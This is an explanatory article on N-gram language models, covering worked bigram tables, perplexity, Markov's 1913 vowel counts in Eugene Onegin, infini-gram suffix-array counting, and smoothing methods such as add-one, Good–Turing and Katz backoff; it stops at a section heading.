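# N-gram language models and whether they learn the language they model

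## What is an N-gram model, and how is it built from a text?

An N-gram language model predicts the next word of a text from the few words just before it. An N-gram is a run of N consecutive words. For example, "the dog" is a bigram (N = 2) and "the dog slept" is a trigram (N = 3). The model relies only on counts of how often each short run of words occurs in a corpus, which is a fixed, finite body of text. For several decades, N-gram models were the usual way for computers to rank word sequences by likelihood, mostly in speech recognition and machine translation. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also trained to predict upcoming words, but they use neural networks instead of a table of counts.

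An N-gram model is just a table of probabilities, each calculated by dividing one count by another. Anyone with the corpus could check every probability by hand, given enough time. This makes the model a good test case for an old question in linguistics and psychology, which is whether a device that predicts the words of a language fairly well has learned the language, part of it, or none of it. The answer depends a good deal on what exactly the device does.

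### From whole sentences to short contexts

*An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) describes a language model as a probability distribution over strings of words, meant to reflect how often each string occurs as a sentence. If about one in a hundred spoken sentences is "hello", a model of spoken English should give "hello" a probability of about 0.01.

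Counting alone could give the probability of "hello", but it fails for nearly everything longer. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) ask how likely "blue" is to be the next word after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". In principle, one could count how often "blue" follows this line and divide by how often the line occurs. But even the entire web is too small for this, because people keep making up new sentences, and a history of eight words may never have occurred before.

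The chain rule of probability breaks the problem into smaller pieces. For a sentence of n words it runs:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The probability of "the dog slept" is the probability that a sentence opens with "the", times the probability of "dog" given "the", times the probability of "slept" given "the dog". The rule is exact and holds for any sequence, but it doesn't help much by itself, since the last factor still depends on all the words before it.

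What makes counting feasible is the Markov assumption, which bears the name of Andrei Markov, the Russian mathematician who tried out the idea on the letters of a poem in 1913. It throws away all of the history except the last N−1 words, which form the context:

P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ≈ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁), where the n in the subscript stands for N

A bigram model predicts the next word from the one word before it, and a trigram model uses the two words before it. In the Walden Pond example, a bigram model uses only "beautifully" and ignores the earlier words, including "water" and "Pond". People who use these models know that this is wrong as a description of English. They use short contexts because short runs of words recur in a corpus even when whole sentences do not, so the model can be built by counting them.

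### A table from three sentences

Take a corpus of three sentences:

- the dog chased the cat
- the cat saw the bird
- the dog slept

Put a start mark before each sentence and an end mark after it. The start mark gives the first word something to follow. The end mark is one more item for the model to predict, as if it were a word. Now go through the corpus and note, for every word, what comes next. "The" occurs five times, and the next word is "dog" twice, "cat" twice and "bird" once. Dividing the count of the pair by the count of the context gives the relative-frequency estimate:

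P(dog | the) = count(the dog) / count(the) = 2/5

Doing the same for every context yields the complete bigram table.

| Context | Occurrences | What follows, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| start mark | 3 | the 1 |
| the | 5 | dog 2/5, cat 2/5, bird 1/5 |
| dog | 2 | chased 1/2, slept 1/2 |
| cat | 2 | saw 1/2, end mark 1/2 |
| chased | 1 | the 1 |
| saw | 1 | the 1 |
| bird | 1 | end mark 1 |
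| slept | 1 | end mark 1 |

This table is the whole model. Any pair missing from it, such as "bird slept", has probability zero. The probability of "the dog slept" is the product of four numbers from the table: 1 for "the" at the start, 2/5 for "dog" after "the", 1/2 for "slept" after "dog", and 1 for the end mark after "slept". The product is 0.2.

Without the end mark, the probabilities of all strings would not sum to 1. Every sentence in the corpus opens with "the", so the one-word string "the" would have probability 1, and longer strings would push the total above 1. Chen and Goodman, like Jurafsky and Martin, point out that without an end mark the probabilities of the strings of each length sum to 1 separately, so the total over all lengths is infinite.

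With the end mark, the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, which is easy to check for a corpus this small. From any "the", the table gives five routes, each with probability 1/5. Three finish the sentence ("bird", "cat", "dog slept") and two lead to another "the" ("dog chased the", "cat saw the"). Sentences with one "the" therefore have a total probability of 3/5. Those with two have 2/5 × 3/5, or 6/25, those with three have 12/125, and the full series adds up to exactly 1.

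A trigram table works the same way, but with two start marks before each sentence so that the first word has a full context. The table now separates the five occurrences of "the" by what comes before them. At the start of a sentence, "the" leads to "dog" with probability 2/3 and to "cat" with probability 1/3. After "chased" it leads only to "cat", and after "saw" only to "bird". The probability of "the dog slept" rises from 1/5 to 1/3. The predictions are sharper but rest on less evidence, since "chased the" and "saw the" occur only once each. Longer contexts therefore need bigger corpora. Chen and Goodman reported that trigrams were the longest n-grams in wide use at a time when a typical corpus had many millions of words.

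Real tables differ from this one only in size. Jurafsky and Martin print part of a bigram table built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "I" is about 0.33. Multiplying the bigram probabilities for the sentence "I want English food" gives 0.000031. For a long text, the product would be too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

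### Measuring how well the table predicts

Given two models and one text, the better model is the one that assigns the text a higher probability. The raw probability is awkward to report, though, because it gets smaller as the text gets longer. The usual measures divide the length out. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per prediction:

H = −(1/W) × log₂ P(text)

Here W is the number of predictions, which means all the words plus the end marks. The start marks don't count, as the model never has to predict them. The unit is bits because a model that assigns probabilities can also drive a compression program, and H is roughly the number of bits per word that the compressed text would take up. Perplexity puts the same quantity on a different scale:

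Perplexity = 2ᴴ = P(text)^(−1/W)

In other words, it is the inverse of the average probability per word, where the average is the geometric mean. Lower is better.

For "the dog slept" the model makes four predictions, and the sentence's probability is 0.2. The base-2 logarithm of 0.2 is about −2.32, so the cross-entropy is 0.58 bits and the perplexity is the fourth root of 5, about 1.5. Perplexity can be read as a number of equally likely options, so each prediction from the table is, on average, about as hard as choosing among 1.5 equally likely words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three colour words. If a model gives each colour a probability of 1/3, its perplexity is 3 on any text. If it gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, a text of four reds and one blue has a perplexity of 1.89, even though there are still three words to choose from.

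A unigram model (N = 1) ignores context and uses only the overall frequency of each item. The corpus has 16 items to predict, 13 words and three end marks, so the four probabilities for the words and end mark of "the dog slept" become 5/16, 2/16, 1/16 and 3/16, and the perplexity rises from 1.5 to about 6.8. Context also lowers perplexity on real text. Jurafsky and Martin built unigram, bigram and trigram models from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the paper. The perplexities were 962, 170 and 109, so most of the improvement came from the first word of context.

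The *Journal* test was fair because the test text was held out, meaning that it was not used in the counting. The figure of 1.5 makes the little model look better than it is, since "the dog slept" is one of the sentences that went into the table. On a new sentence the model can fail completely. "The bird slept" contains a pair with a count of zero, which makes the whole product zero and the perplexity infinite. Practical models avoid this with smoothing, which moves some probability to unseen sequences. Perplexity figures are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and a lower perplexity usually, but not always, means better results in an application.

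### Generating text from the table

The table can also produce text, through a process called sampling. Sampling begins at the start mark, picks a next word at random according to the probabilities in that row, moves to that word's row, and repeats until it picks the end mark. To pick words using random numbers between 0 and 1, we give each word a section of that range as long as its probability. After "the", a number below 0.4 means "dog", one between 0.4 and 0.8 means "cat", and anything higher means "bird".

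Suppose the first number is 0.13, which gives "dog". After "dog" the line splits in half, and 0.31 falls in the half for "chased". Only "the" can follow "chased". Then 0.92 gives "bird", the end mark follows, and the result is "the dog chased the bird". Different numbers could also have given "the dog chased the dog slept". The row for "dog" has the same two continuations the second time, because a bigram table doesn't record what came earlier in the sentence.

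In 1948, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, sampled text from a series of such models to show how they get closer to English. The first model drew symbols at random from a set of 27 (the letters and the space). The next ones used the frequencies of single letters, letter pairs and letter triples, and the last ones used whole words instead of letters.

| What the model uses | Part of Shannon's sample |
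|---|---|
| Letters, all equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Frequencies of single letters | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| Letter triples | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| Frequencies of single words | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| Word pairs | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon generated text from letter pairs using a book instead of a table of probabilities. He opened the book at random and wrote down a letter, then opened it at another page, read on until that letter appeared, and wrote down the letter that came after it. He then looked for the new letter on another page, and so on. Common pairs appear in the book more often than rare ones, so he was more likely to pick them. The same method works for words, although Shannon remarked that going beyond word pairs would take an enormous amount of labour.

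Shannon also noticed that the samples resemble ordinary text over about twice the distance that the model takes into account. The word-pair model uses only one word of context, but stretches of four or more words from its sample fit easily into ordinary sentences. Computers later took over the work, and longer contexts produce more fluent text. Jurafsky and Martin sampled from several models, including a trigram model of Shakespeare's works that produced "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty."

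### What people used the models for

In practice, N-gram models were used to choose between candidate texts, and generating text was mostly a demonstration. They were used above all in speech recognition, where groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University independently applied them in the 1970s. A speech recogniser must find the most probable sentence given a sound signal. By Bayes' rule, this is the sentence that maximises the probability of the sound given the sentence, multiplied by the probability of the sentence itself. The N-gram model supplies the second probability. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much alike, but "back soonish" is the more probable sequence. The handbook chapter *Statistical Language Modeling* (2010) describes how translation and spelling correction fit the same scheme, with a foreign sentence or a mistyped text in place of the sound.

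Neural language models have since replaced N-gram models as general-purpose predictors of text. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of model on one corpus of synthetic stories. Transformers, the networks inside large language models, predicted best at the longer contexts, well ahead of count-based models. N-gram models and counts still have narrower uses. The speech recogniser in *Open Source State-Of-the-Art Solution for Romanian Speech Recognition* (2025) pairs a neural network with a 6-gram model that helps select the transcription. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) gave transformers a large table of N-gram counts as an extra input, and estimated that ordinary transformers would need 46 to 89 percent more computing to predict text equally well.

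## Why can its probabilities be read directly from the text?

An N-gram model works in a closed input setting, where its only source of information is a fixed, listed corpus. It has no dictionary, grammar or earlier experience. By contrast, nobody has a complete list of the sentences a human learner has heard. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that even a speaker who only kept statistics on past words would hold them in an internal state that observers cannot inspect.

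In a closed setting, the counts can be checked. For a separate, mathematical reason, an n-gram model's probabilities can be calculated as plain ratios of two counts. Most statistical models need fitting, where a program starts from a guess and adjusts it many times, but n-gram models can skip this step.

### Why counting is enough

A common way to choose the probabilities in a model is maximum likelihood. Of all the values the probabilities could take, we pick the ones that make the corpus as probable as possible. For a bigram model, let n(a, b) be the number of times that word b follows word a, and let n(a) be the number of times that a occurs as a context. Every occurrence of the pair contributes the same factor, P(b | a), so the probability of the whole corpus is

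L = ∏ P(b | a)^n(a, b)

with one factor for each pair of words. Lecture slides from the University of Pune write the likelihood in this form. The order of the text has dropped out of the formula, and only the pair counts remain. Two texts with the same pair counts are equally probable under any bigram model, however differently they read.

Products are awkward to maximise, so we take logarithms:

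log L = Σ n(a, b) × log P(b | a)

Raising any probability raises this sum, but the probabilities in each row of the table must add up to 1, so a gain for one word is a loss for another. The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ(a) that enforces the constraint for row a. Setting the derivative for each pair to zero gives

n(a, b) / P(b | a) − λ(a) = 0, and therefore P(b | a) = n(a, b) / λ(a)

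The probabilities in a row are thus proportional to the counts. Since they must add up to 1, λ(a) has to equal the sum of the counts in the row, which is n(a). The result is the relative-frequency estimate:

P(b | a) = n(a, b) / n(a)

Carnegie Mellon University's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2008) derives the result in two ways, with Lagrange multipliers and by eliminating one probability from each row. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so a program searching for the maximum cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

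In the three-sentence corpus, "dog" and "cat" each follow "the" twice, and "bird" follows it once. Using these proportions as probabilities gives the five continuations a joint probability of (2/5)² × (2/5)² × 1/5, or 0.00512. Giving each animal a probability of one third lowers this to 0.00412, and any other split also gives a lower joint probability than the observed one.

The calculation is the same for longer contexts, except that *a* stands for N−1 words instead of one. Training an N-gram model therefore means going through the text once, counting word sequences, and dividing the counts. This requires no starting guess or search, and the model has no hidden quantities to infer.

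### Markov's count of *Eugene Onegin*

The poem that Markov used in 1913 was Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*. He took the first 20,000 letters, ignored spaces and punctuation, and sorted the letters into vowels and consonants. There were 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants, and in 1,104 places a vowel came directly after another vowel. The other 7,534 vowels came after consonants. Dividing by the count of each context gives

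P(vowel | vowel) = 1,104 / 8,638 = 0.128

P(vowel | consonant) = 7,534 / 11,362 = 0.663

In modern terms, this is a bigram model with a vocabulary of two items, vowel and consonant. Vowels make up 43.2 percent of the poem's letters. If each letter were independent of its neighbour, the poem would have about 3,731 vowel pairs (Hayes, 2013, *First Links in the Markov Chain*). It has fewer than a third of that number because vowels and consonants tend to alternate.

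Markov then looked two letters back. He found 115 runs of three vowels and 505 runs of three consonants, according to *A. A. Markov, ses probabilités en chaîne et les statistiques linguistiques* (Petruszewycz, 1979), an account of his paper. The remaining probabilities follow from these counts by subtraction.

| Letters just before | Probability that the next letter is a vowel |
|---|---|
| vowel | 0.128 |
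| vowel, vowel | 0.104 |
| consonant, vowel | 0.131 |
| consonant | 0.663 |
| vowel, consonant | 0.559 |
| consonant, consonant | 0.868 |

The extra letter of context makes a large difference after a consonant, because a third consonant in a row is rare, but only a small difference after a vowel.

Markov wanted to win a mathematical argument, not to learn anything about Russian. Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematician with theological training, had claimed in 1902 that the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many trials settles near a fixed value, holds only for independent events. According to Hayes, Nekrasov then argued that crime figures and other social statistics follow the law of large numbers, so the human acts behind them must be independent and therefore free. Markov thought this was an abuse of mathematics. In 1906 he proved that the law also holds for certain chains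 of dependent events, and he later tried out the theory on real data from *Eugene Onegin*. Link notes in *Traces of the Mouth* that Markov did not comment further on what the findings meant.

The trial went as follows. Markov cut the text into 200 blocks of 100 letters and counted the vowels in each. With independent letters, the variance of these counts (the average squared distance from their mean) should be about 24.5. He found 5.1, which is 0.208 times as large. His theory predicts this ratio from the probabilities in the table. With δ as the difference between the two one-letter probabilities, 0.128 − 0.663 = −0.535, the formula is

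(1 + δ) / (1 − δ) = 0.303

A longer formula that uses two letters of context gives 0.195, much closer to the observed 0.208. When Markov regrouped the letters so that neighbours in the poem mostly ended up in different groups, the variance rose to 28.9, not far from the value for independent letters. So the table correctly predicted a feature of the text that Markov had measured separately, and did so more accurately with the longer context.

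Markov remarked that the exercise requires nothing but a book. Anyone can therefore repeat the count, and find and correct the mistakes that human counters make. Petruszewycz got totals that did not match Markov's, but judged that any remaining errors were too few to affect the argument. Hayes tried the method by hand on an English translation and missed 62 of 248 vowel pairs. Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, recounted the same 76 stanzas by computer, in modern spelling. The two predicted ratios were 0.303 and 0.199, against Markov's 0.303 and 0.195.

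### A frequency in the corpus and a tendency of the language

The figure 0.128 can mean two things that are easily confused. It describes Markov's sample of 20,000 letters, where 12.8 percent of the 8,638 vowels are followed by another vowel. Apart from counting mistakes, this frequency has no margin of error. But people also use such figures to estimate how likely one vowel is to follow another in Pushkin's verse or in Russian generally. They can't observe that likelihood directly, so they have to infer it from a sample.

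Statisticians attach a standard error to such an inference, which indicates how much the figure would typically vary between samples of the same size. The simple formula treats the 8,638 vowels as independent trials with the same chance p of a vowel coming next:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.128 × 0.872 / 8,638) ≈ 0.0036

This puts the underlying probability between about 0.121 and 0.135, with the usual 95 percent confidence.

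The range is only approximate, because the letters are not independent trials with a constant probability. The formula would work well for a long text if each letter depended only on the previous one. But Markov's figures show that the chance of a second vowel is 0.131 or 0.104, depending on the letter before the first one. The poem also changes, as Sabatini found that runs of three vowels or three consonants become more common in its later parts.

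Dependence has a much bigger effect on the precision of the overall share of vowels, 0.432. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.0035, while the variation between Markov's blocks implies 0.0016. Vowels and consonants tend to alternate, which keeps the number of vowels in any stretch of text close to the average, so the sample gives a more precise estimate than 20,000 coin tosses would. In a text where similar items clumped together, the simple formula would make the estimate look too precise.

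A standard error also doesn't measure how much the probability would differ in other kinds of text. Markov later examined 100,000 letters of prose by Sergei Aksakov, another Russian writer. Petruszewycz reports 6,588 vowel pairs, which, out of 44,898 vowels, gives a probability of 0.147 for a vowel after a vowel. The gap between this and the 0.128 for *Onegin* is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling. Each number is correct for its own text, but neither holds for Russian in general. Hayes found 0.175 in 20,000 letters of an English translation of *Onegin*.

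With words the problem is far worse, because most contexts are rare. If a context occurs once in the corpus, the word after it gets a probability of 1 and every other word gets 0. These probabilities describe the corpus exactly, but they are nearly always wrong for the language. Pereira says that relative frequencies "badly" overfit, meaning that they match the accidents of the sample too closely to predict new text well. Practical models therefore adjust these frequencies by smoothing.

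### Decisions that come before the counting

The counts depend on the text and on decisions about what to count. Markov left out the Russian hard and soft signs and classed every other letter as either a vowel or a consonant. He also counted pairs of letters that spanned the gaps between words and stanzas. Different decisions would have produced a different table from the same poem. Petruszewycz mentions that a later scholar, Gustav Herdan, thought linguists could object to some of Markov's choices.

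The probability that one letter follows another depends on what counts as "follows". Basharin, Langville and Naumov, in *The Life and Work of A. A. Markov*, give 0.552 as the probability of a vowel after a vowel in the Aksakov text, which would mean that vowels cluster in his prose. Petruszewycz explains that in one part of the study Markov treated letters as consecutive when one other letter stood between them. In the first 10,000 letters, that method gave 2,470 pairs for 4,462 vowels, or 0.554. The 0.552 figure evidently comes from that method and not from counting adjacent letters.

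The builder of a word model has to decide whether "don't" is one word or two and whether "The" and "the" are the same word. Many current systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Counting Clues* (2025) uses infini-gram, a public service that returns N-gram counts from very large corpora, and notes that a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and therefore the counts. According to the service's manual, *API Endpoint*, a search for "a" returns the count of the word-initial token "a", not of the letter.

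Builders of N-gram models also choose the vocabulary, often replacing rare words with a single "unknown" mark, which then has a large count. The counts also depend on marking where sentences begin and end. Without these marks, the three-sentence corpus would contain the pair "cat the", because one sentence ends in "cat" and the next begins with "the".

Maximum likelihood is not a useful way to choose N. Splitting a context into longer ones never lowers the probability of the corpus and usually raises it, so the longest contexts always score best. With long enough contexts, the model would just reproduce the corpus. Held-out text is a better guide. In the comparison of models by Das and colleagues, a count-based model that combined its longest match with single-word frequencies improved up to N = 4. Beyond that it got worse and then levelled off, as long exact matches became rare.

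### Models with parameters that nobody can count

Many language models contain quantities that can't be observed in a text. A hidden Markov model, for example, assumes that each word is produced by an unseen state, such as "noun" or "verb". It has one set of probabilities for moving from state to state and another for which word each state produces. To count how often a verb follows a noun, we would need to know which words were nouns and which were verbs, but in unlabeled text "saw" could be either. Counting would work if someone labeled every word by hand, but only because the labels would then be part of the corpus.

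Without labels, the usual method is expectation-maximisation, or EM. A program starts with a guess at all the probabilities and uses it to work out how likely each state is at each place in the text. One occurrence of "saw" might count as 0.7 of a verb and 0.3 of a noun. The program adds up these fractional counts, divides them as it would whole counts to get new probabilities, and repeats the process. The University of Washington's *STAT 534* gives formulas for the state probabilities EM needs. Each round makes the corpus at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best, and different starting guesses can lead to different models.

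The state of an N-gram model is just the last N−1 words, which are visible in the text. By contrast, Pereira argues that any model that assigns a grammatical analysis to sentences needs hidden variables, because the text doesn't show that analysis. He notes that finding the best probabilities for hidden structure would take computers impractically long in most cases, although EM and similar methods have worked well in practice. He uses EM for a model in which unseen word classes link each word to the next.

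Neural networks can't be built by counting either, even when they use the same short context. The comparison by Das and colleagues included networks that took in a fixed window of N−1 tokens, as an N-gram table does. Such a network turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of weights to get a probability for each possible next token. The same weights help to predict what follows many different contexts, so no single weight corresponds to a count. The weights can't be read off the corpus, even if it is as fixed and public as Markov's 20,000 letters, so a program has to find them by repeated small adjustments.

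The probabilities of some smoothed N-gram models can't be read entirely from the text, because these models mix predictions from short and long contexts using weights that have to be fitted. But there are few of these weights, and the counts behind the predictions are still visible.

### Reading counts from trillions of words

Markov's table had only four probabilities, but a table for a modern corpus would be far larger. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) estimates that storing all the 5-gram counts for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and longer N-grams would need far more. Instead of a table, the paper's system, infini-gram, stores the text in a form that makes it quick to count any sequence on demand.

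The main tool is a suffix array. Take every position in the text, consider everything from that position to the end, and sort these endings alphabetically. The array is the list of starting positions in sorted order. For the short string "aabaca", which Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, it looks like this:

| Place in sorted order | Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
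| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

All the endings that begin with the same sequence sit next to each other. Those beginning with "a" occupy places 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only the ending in place 3 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once, and the probability of "b" after "a" is 1/4. To count a sequence, a program only needs to find the first and last places in its block, which it can do by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For a trillion tokens, about 40 halvings are enough.

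Because the array can count sequences of any length, there is no need to fix N in advance. Infini-gram looks for the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and uses that run as the context. Suppose the prompt is "I love natural language". If "natural language" is in the corpus but "love natural language" is not, the probability of "processing" is

count(natural language processing) / count(natural language)

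Liu and colleagues call this an ∞-gram model. It is a form of backoff, which means using a shorter context when a longer one gives no count. But it shortens the context only if the context itself never occurs, so all candidates for the next word share the same context and their probabilities add up to 1 without correction.

The indexes in the 2024 paper covered 5 trillion tokens. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days to build on a single machine with 128 processors. Counting how often a sequence occurs in that corpus took less than 20 milliseconds on average, and computing an ∞-gram probability took up to 200 milliseconds.

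To test the ∞-gram model's predictions, Liu and colleagues built an index from 360 billion tokens and removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. The ∞-gram model was correct for 47 percent of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. The median length of the matching sequence, including the predicted token, was 7 tokens. When that length was 16 or more, accuracy was above 75 percent. The model was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, but poor at predicting which name would come up.

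The experiment also measured how far a frequency can differ from a tendency. For more than half of the tokens, the longest matching context had only one continuation anywhere in the corpus, so the count ratio gave that continuation a probability of 1. It was the actual next token about 75 percent of the time. That is a strong result for plain counting, but it means these predictions were wrong in about a quarter of cases despite their assigned certainty. Liu and colleagues found that how often a context occurred made little difference to accuracy, even for contexts that occurred only once or twice.

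The model's own perplexity was not computed because the model gives zero probability to many words that do occur. Mixing its predictions with those of neural models lowered the neural models' perplexity by up to 73 percent. Those neural models were Llama 2, from 2023, and older ones, so the size of the gain is mostly of historical interest.

The service's largest single index now holds about 4.6 trillion tokens, close to the combined total in 2024. A user who asks for a probability gets both counts and their quotient, and so can check the division. But when a user asks for a full list of possible next tokens after a context that occurs more than 1,000 times, infini-gram examines at most 1,000 of those occurrences and marks the result as approximate.

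Later systems have made the indexes smaller or faster. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed structure, the FM-index, that takes up 44 percent as much space as the text itself, while the original infini-gram index takes up several times as much space as the text. The compressed version is slower, needing up to 25 seconds to count a 1,000-byte string in the largest collection, but it works on raw characters, so token boundaries no longer affect the counts. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, and the collections listed in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* now total about 83 terabytes. For models with a small fixed N, an ordinary table is still practical. *DART* (2026), a method for speeding up large language models, uses a trigram table with about 1.3 billion entries and looks up counts in roughly 6 microseconds.

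At this scale, the list of documents matters as much as the counting method, because web collections keep changing and counts may differ between versions. Infini-News, a search service for news text at the University of Graz, searches only one validated release of its corpus and won't start if the index and the document records come from different releases.

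## What does the model do with sequences it has never seen?

"The cat slept" is an ordinary English sentence, and all three of its words occur in the three-sentence corpus. Like "the bird slept", though, it gets a probability of zero from the bigram table:

1 × 2/5 × 0 × 1 = 0

The factors are the probabilities of "the" at the start, "cat" after "the", "slept" after "cat", and the end mark after "slept". The third factor is zero because the corpus has no instance of "cat slept". Collecting more text reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

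### Why most sequences are missing

*On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, trigrams. A corpus of a trillion words contains at most 10¹² of them, or 0.1%. Most of the missing trigrams are gibberish that would rarely appear in any text. Others are good English, but both kinds have a zero in the table. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers".

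Shakespeare's works also contain few of the possible bigrams. Their vocabulary of 29,066 items allows about 844 million pairs, but the text is only 884,647 items long, so it would contain only about a tenth of one percent of those pairs even if none were repeated. The restaurant corpus covers a much narrower subject, but it also has gaps. Jurafsky and Martin print its counts for eight words that go well together, such as "want", "eat" and "lunch", and half of the 64 possible pairs have a count of zero.

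Adding training text reduces the number of unseen sequences slowly. Chen and Goodman built trigram models from up to 10 million sentences of news text and sorted the trigrams in a held-out text by how often each had occurred in the training text. With the largest corpus, about 40 percent of the cross-entropy still came from trigrams that had never occurred in training. Their share of the trigrams themselves would be smaller, since an unseen trigram takes more bits to encode than a familiar one.

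Chen and Goodman note that if the model gives a sentence a probability of zero, a speech recogniser can never choose it, however clear the recording is.

The remedy is smoothing, and every method needs a rule for how much probability to take from the sequences in the corpus and how to divide it among the missing ones.

### Adding one to every count

The simplest method is to pretend that every pair occurred once more than it did:

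P(word | context) = (count(context word) + 1) / (count(context) + V)

V is the number of different items that can come next. The small corpus has seven different words and the end mark, so V is 8. "Cat" occurs twice, so the denominator is 2 + 8 = 10. "Saw" and the end mark, which follow "cat" in the corpus, get 2/10 each, and the other six items get 1/10 each. "The cat slept" now has a probability of 4/11 × 3/13 × 1/10 × 2/9, or about 0.0019. The probability of "the dog slept", which is in the corpus, falls from 0.2 to 0.0037.

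Add-one smoothing takes far too much probability from sequences that the corpus contains. In the restaurant corpus, "to" follows "want" 608 times out of 927, but smoothing adds 1,446 invented counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, so the probability of "to" drops from 0.66 to 0.26. "Chinese" occurs only 158 times, so the invented counts outnumber the real ones by about nine to one, and the probability of "food" after it falls from 0.52 to 0.052. Adding a fraction instead of one does less harm, but Jurafsky and Martin report that this still works poorly for language models.

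Add-one also distributes probability badly. After "cat", it gives "slept" and "the" the same probability, 1/10. Chen and Goodman similarly point out that if neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" is in the corpus, add-one makes them equally likely, although "the" is much more common than "thou".

Finally, add-one needs a closed list of words. If the vocabulary were unlimited, V would be infinite and every probability would be zero. The word "purred" is not on the small corpus's list, so smoothing the pairs gives it no probability. Models that use pieces of words as tokens avoid this problem, because known pieces can form any new word.

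### How much probability belongs to the unseen?

The Good–Turing estimate, which bears the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a better answer to the question of how much to take. The small corpus contains 16 pairs in all, counting repeats and the pairs with start and end marks. Remove one of them and check whether the same pair still occurs among the other 15. If it doesn't, it would have been new to a model built from those 15. This happens exactly when the pair occurs only once in the corpus, and nine of the 16 are like that ("dog slept", for instance). The estimate takes this share as the probability that the next pair will be new:

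P(unseen) = n₁ / N = 9/16

Here n₁ is the number of different pairs that occur exactly once, and N is the total. The same reasoning gives an adjusted count for every pair. If n_r is the number of different pairs that occur r times, a pair with count r gets

r* = (r + 1) × n_{r+1} / n_r

Eight contexts (the start mark and seven words) and eight possible next items make 64 possible pairs. Twelve of them occur, and the other 52 have a count of zero.

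| Count r | Different pairs with this count | Adjusted count r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The adjusted counts still add up to 16, and the unseen pairs now account for 9 of that total. But the last row absurdly gives the most common pair, the start mark followed by "the", a count of zero, because no pair occurs four times. Large corpora have similar gaps among the high counts, so people who use the formula first smooth the n_r values, as Chen and Goodman did in one of their methods.

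The estimate also goes wrong if text is duplicated. If the three sentences are pasted into the corpus a second time, every count doubles, so no pair occurs exactly once and the estimated probability of a new pair drops from 9/16 to zero, although the corpus contains no new information. Chen and Goodman found a milder case in their telephone transcripts, where a long duplicated passage clearly hurt the results of some smoothing methods.

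Good published the estimate in 1953. Pereira remarks that this was before the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked statistical models on the assumption that unseen events must have a probability of zero. The estimate doesn't specify how to divide the 9/16 among the unseen pairs. An even split gives "cat slept" and "cat the" about 0.011 each, so, like add-one, it doesn't distinguish between them. In practice, other methods use Good–Turing as a component.

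### Falling back on shorter contexts

When the corpus has no example of "slept" after "cat", it still shows how common "slept" is in general. Slava Katz of IBM combined this idea with Good–Turing in 1987. Katz's method lowers the counts of the pairs that do occur and divides the savings among the missing ones in proportion to the overall frequency of each word:

P(word | context) = d × count(context word) / count(context), if the count is above zero

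P(word | context) = α × P(word), if the count is zero

The discount d is roughly r*/r, the factor by which Good–Turing shrinks the count. Katz did not discount counts above five because he considered them reliable. The number α depends on the context and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

"Saw" and the end mark each follow "cat" once. Good–Turing discounting reduces a count of 1 to 4/9, so their probabilities fall from 1/2 to 2/9 each. This leaves 5/9 for the six items that never follow "cat". Together these six occur 12 times in the corpus, so "slept", which occurs once, gets 1/12 of the 5/9, or 0.046, and "the", which occurs five times, gets 5/12 of it, or 0.23. A trigram model falls back in the same way, first to bigrams and then to single words.

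The result for "the" is odd because it is slightly higher than the 0.22 for "saw", which does follow "cat" in the corpus.

Katz's method is a form of backoff, so it uses the shorter context only for missing pairs. The alternative is interpolation, which always mixes the long and short contexts:

P(word | context) = λ × P_bigram(word | context) + (1 − λ) × P(word)

With λ at one half, "slept" after "cat" gets 0.031 and "the" gets 0.16. Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer described the general method in 1980. λ has to be chosen using text that was left out of the counts. On the original corpus the best value is always 1, which means no smoothing, because the raw frequencies already fit that text as closely as possible.

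### Counting the company a word keeps
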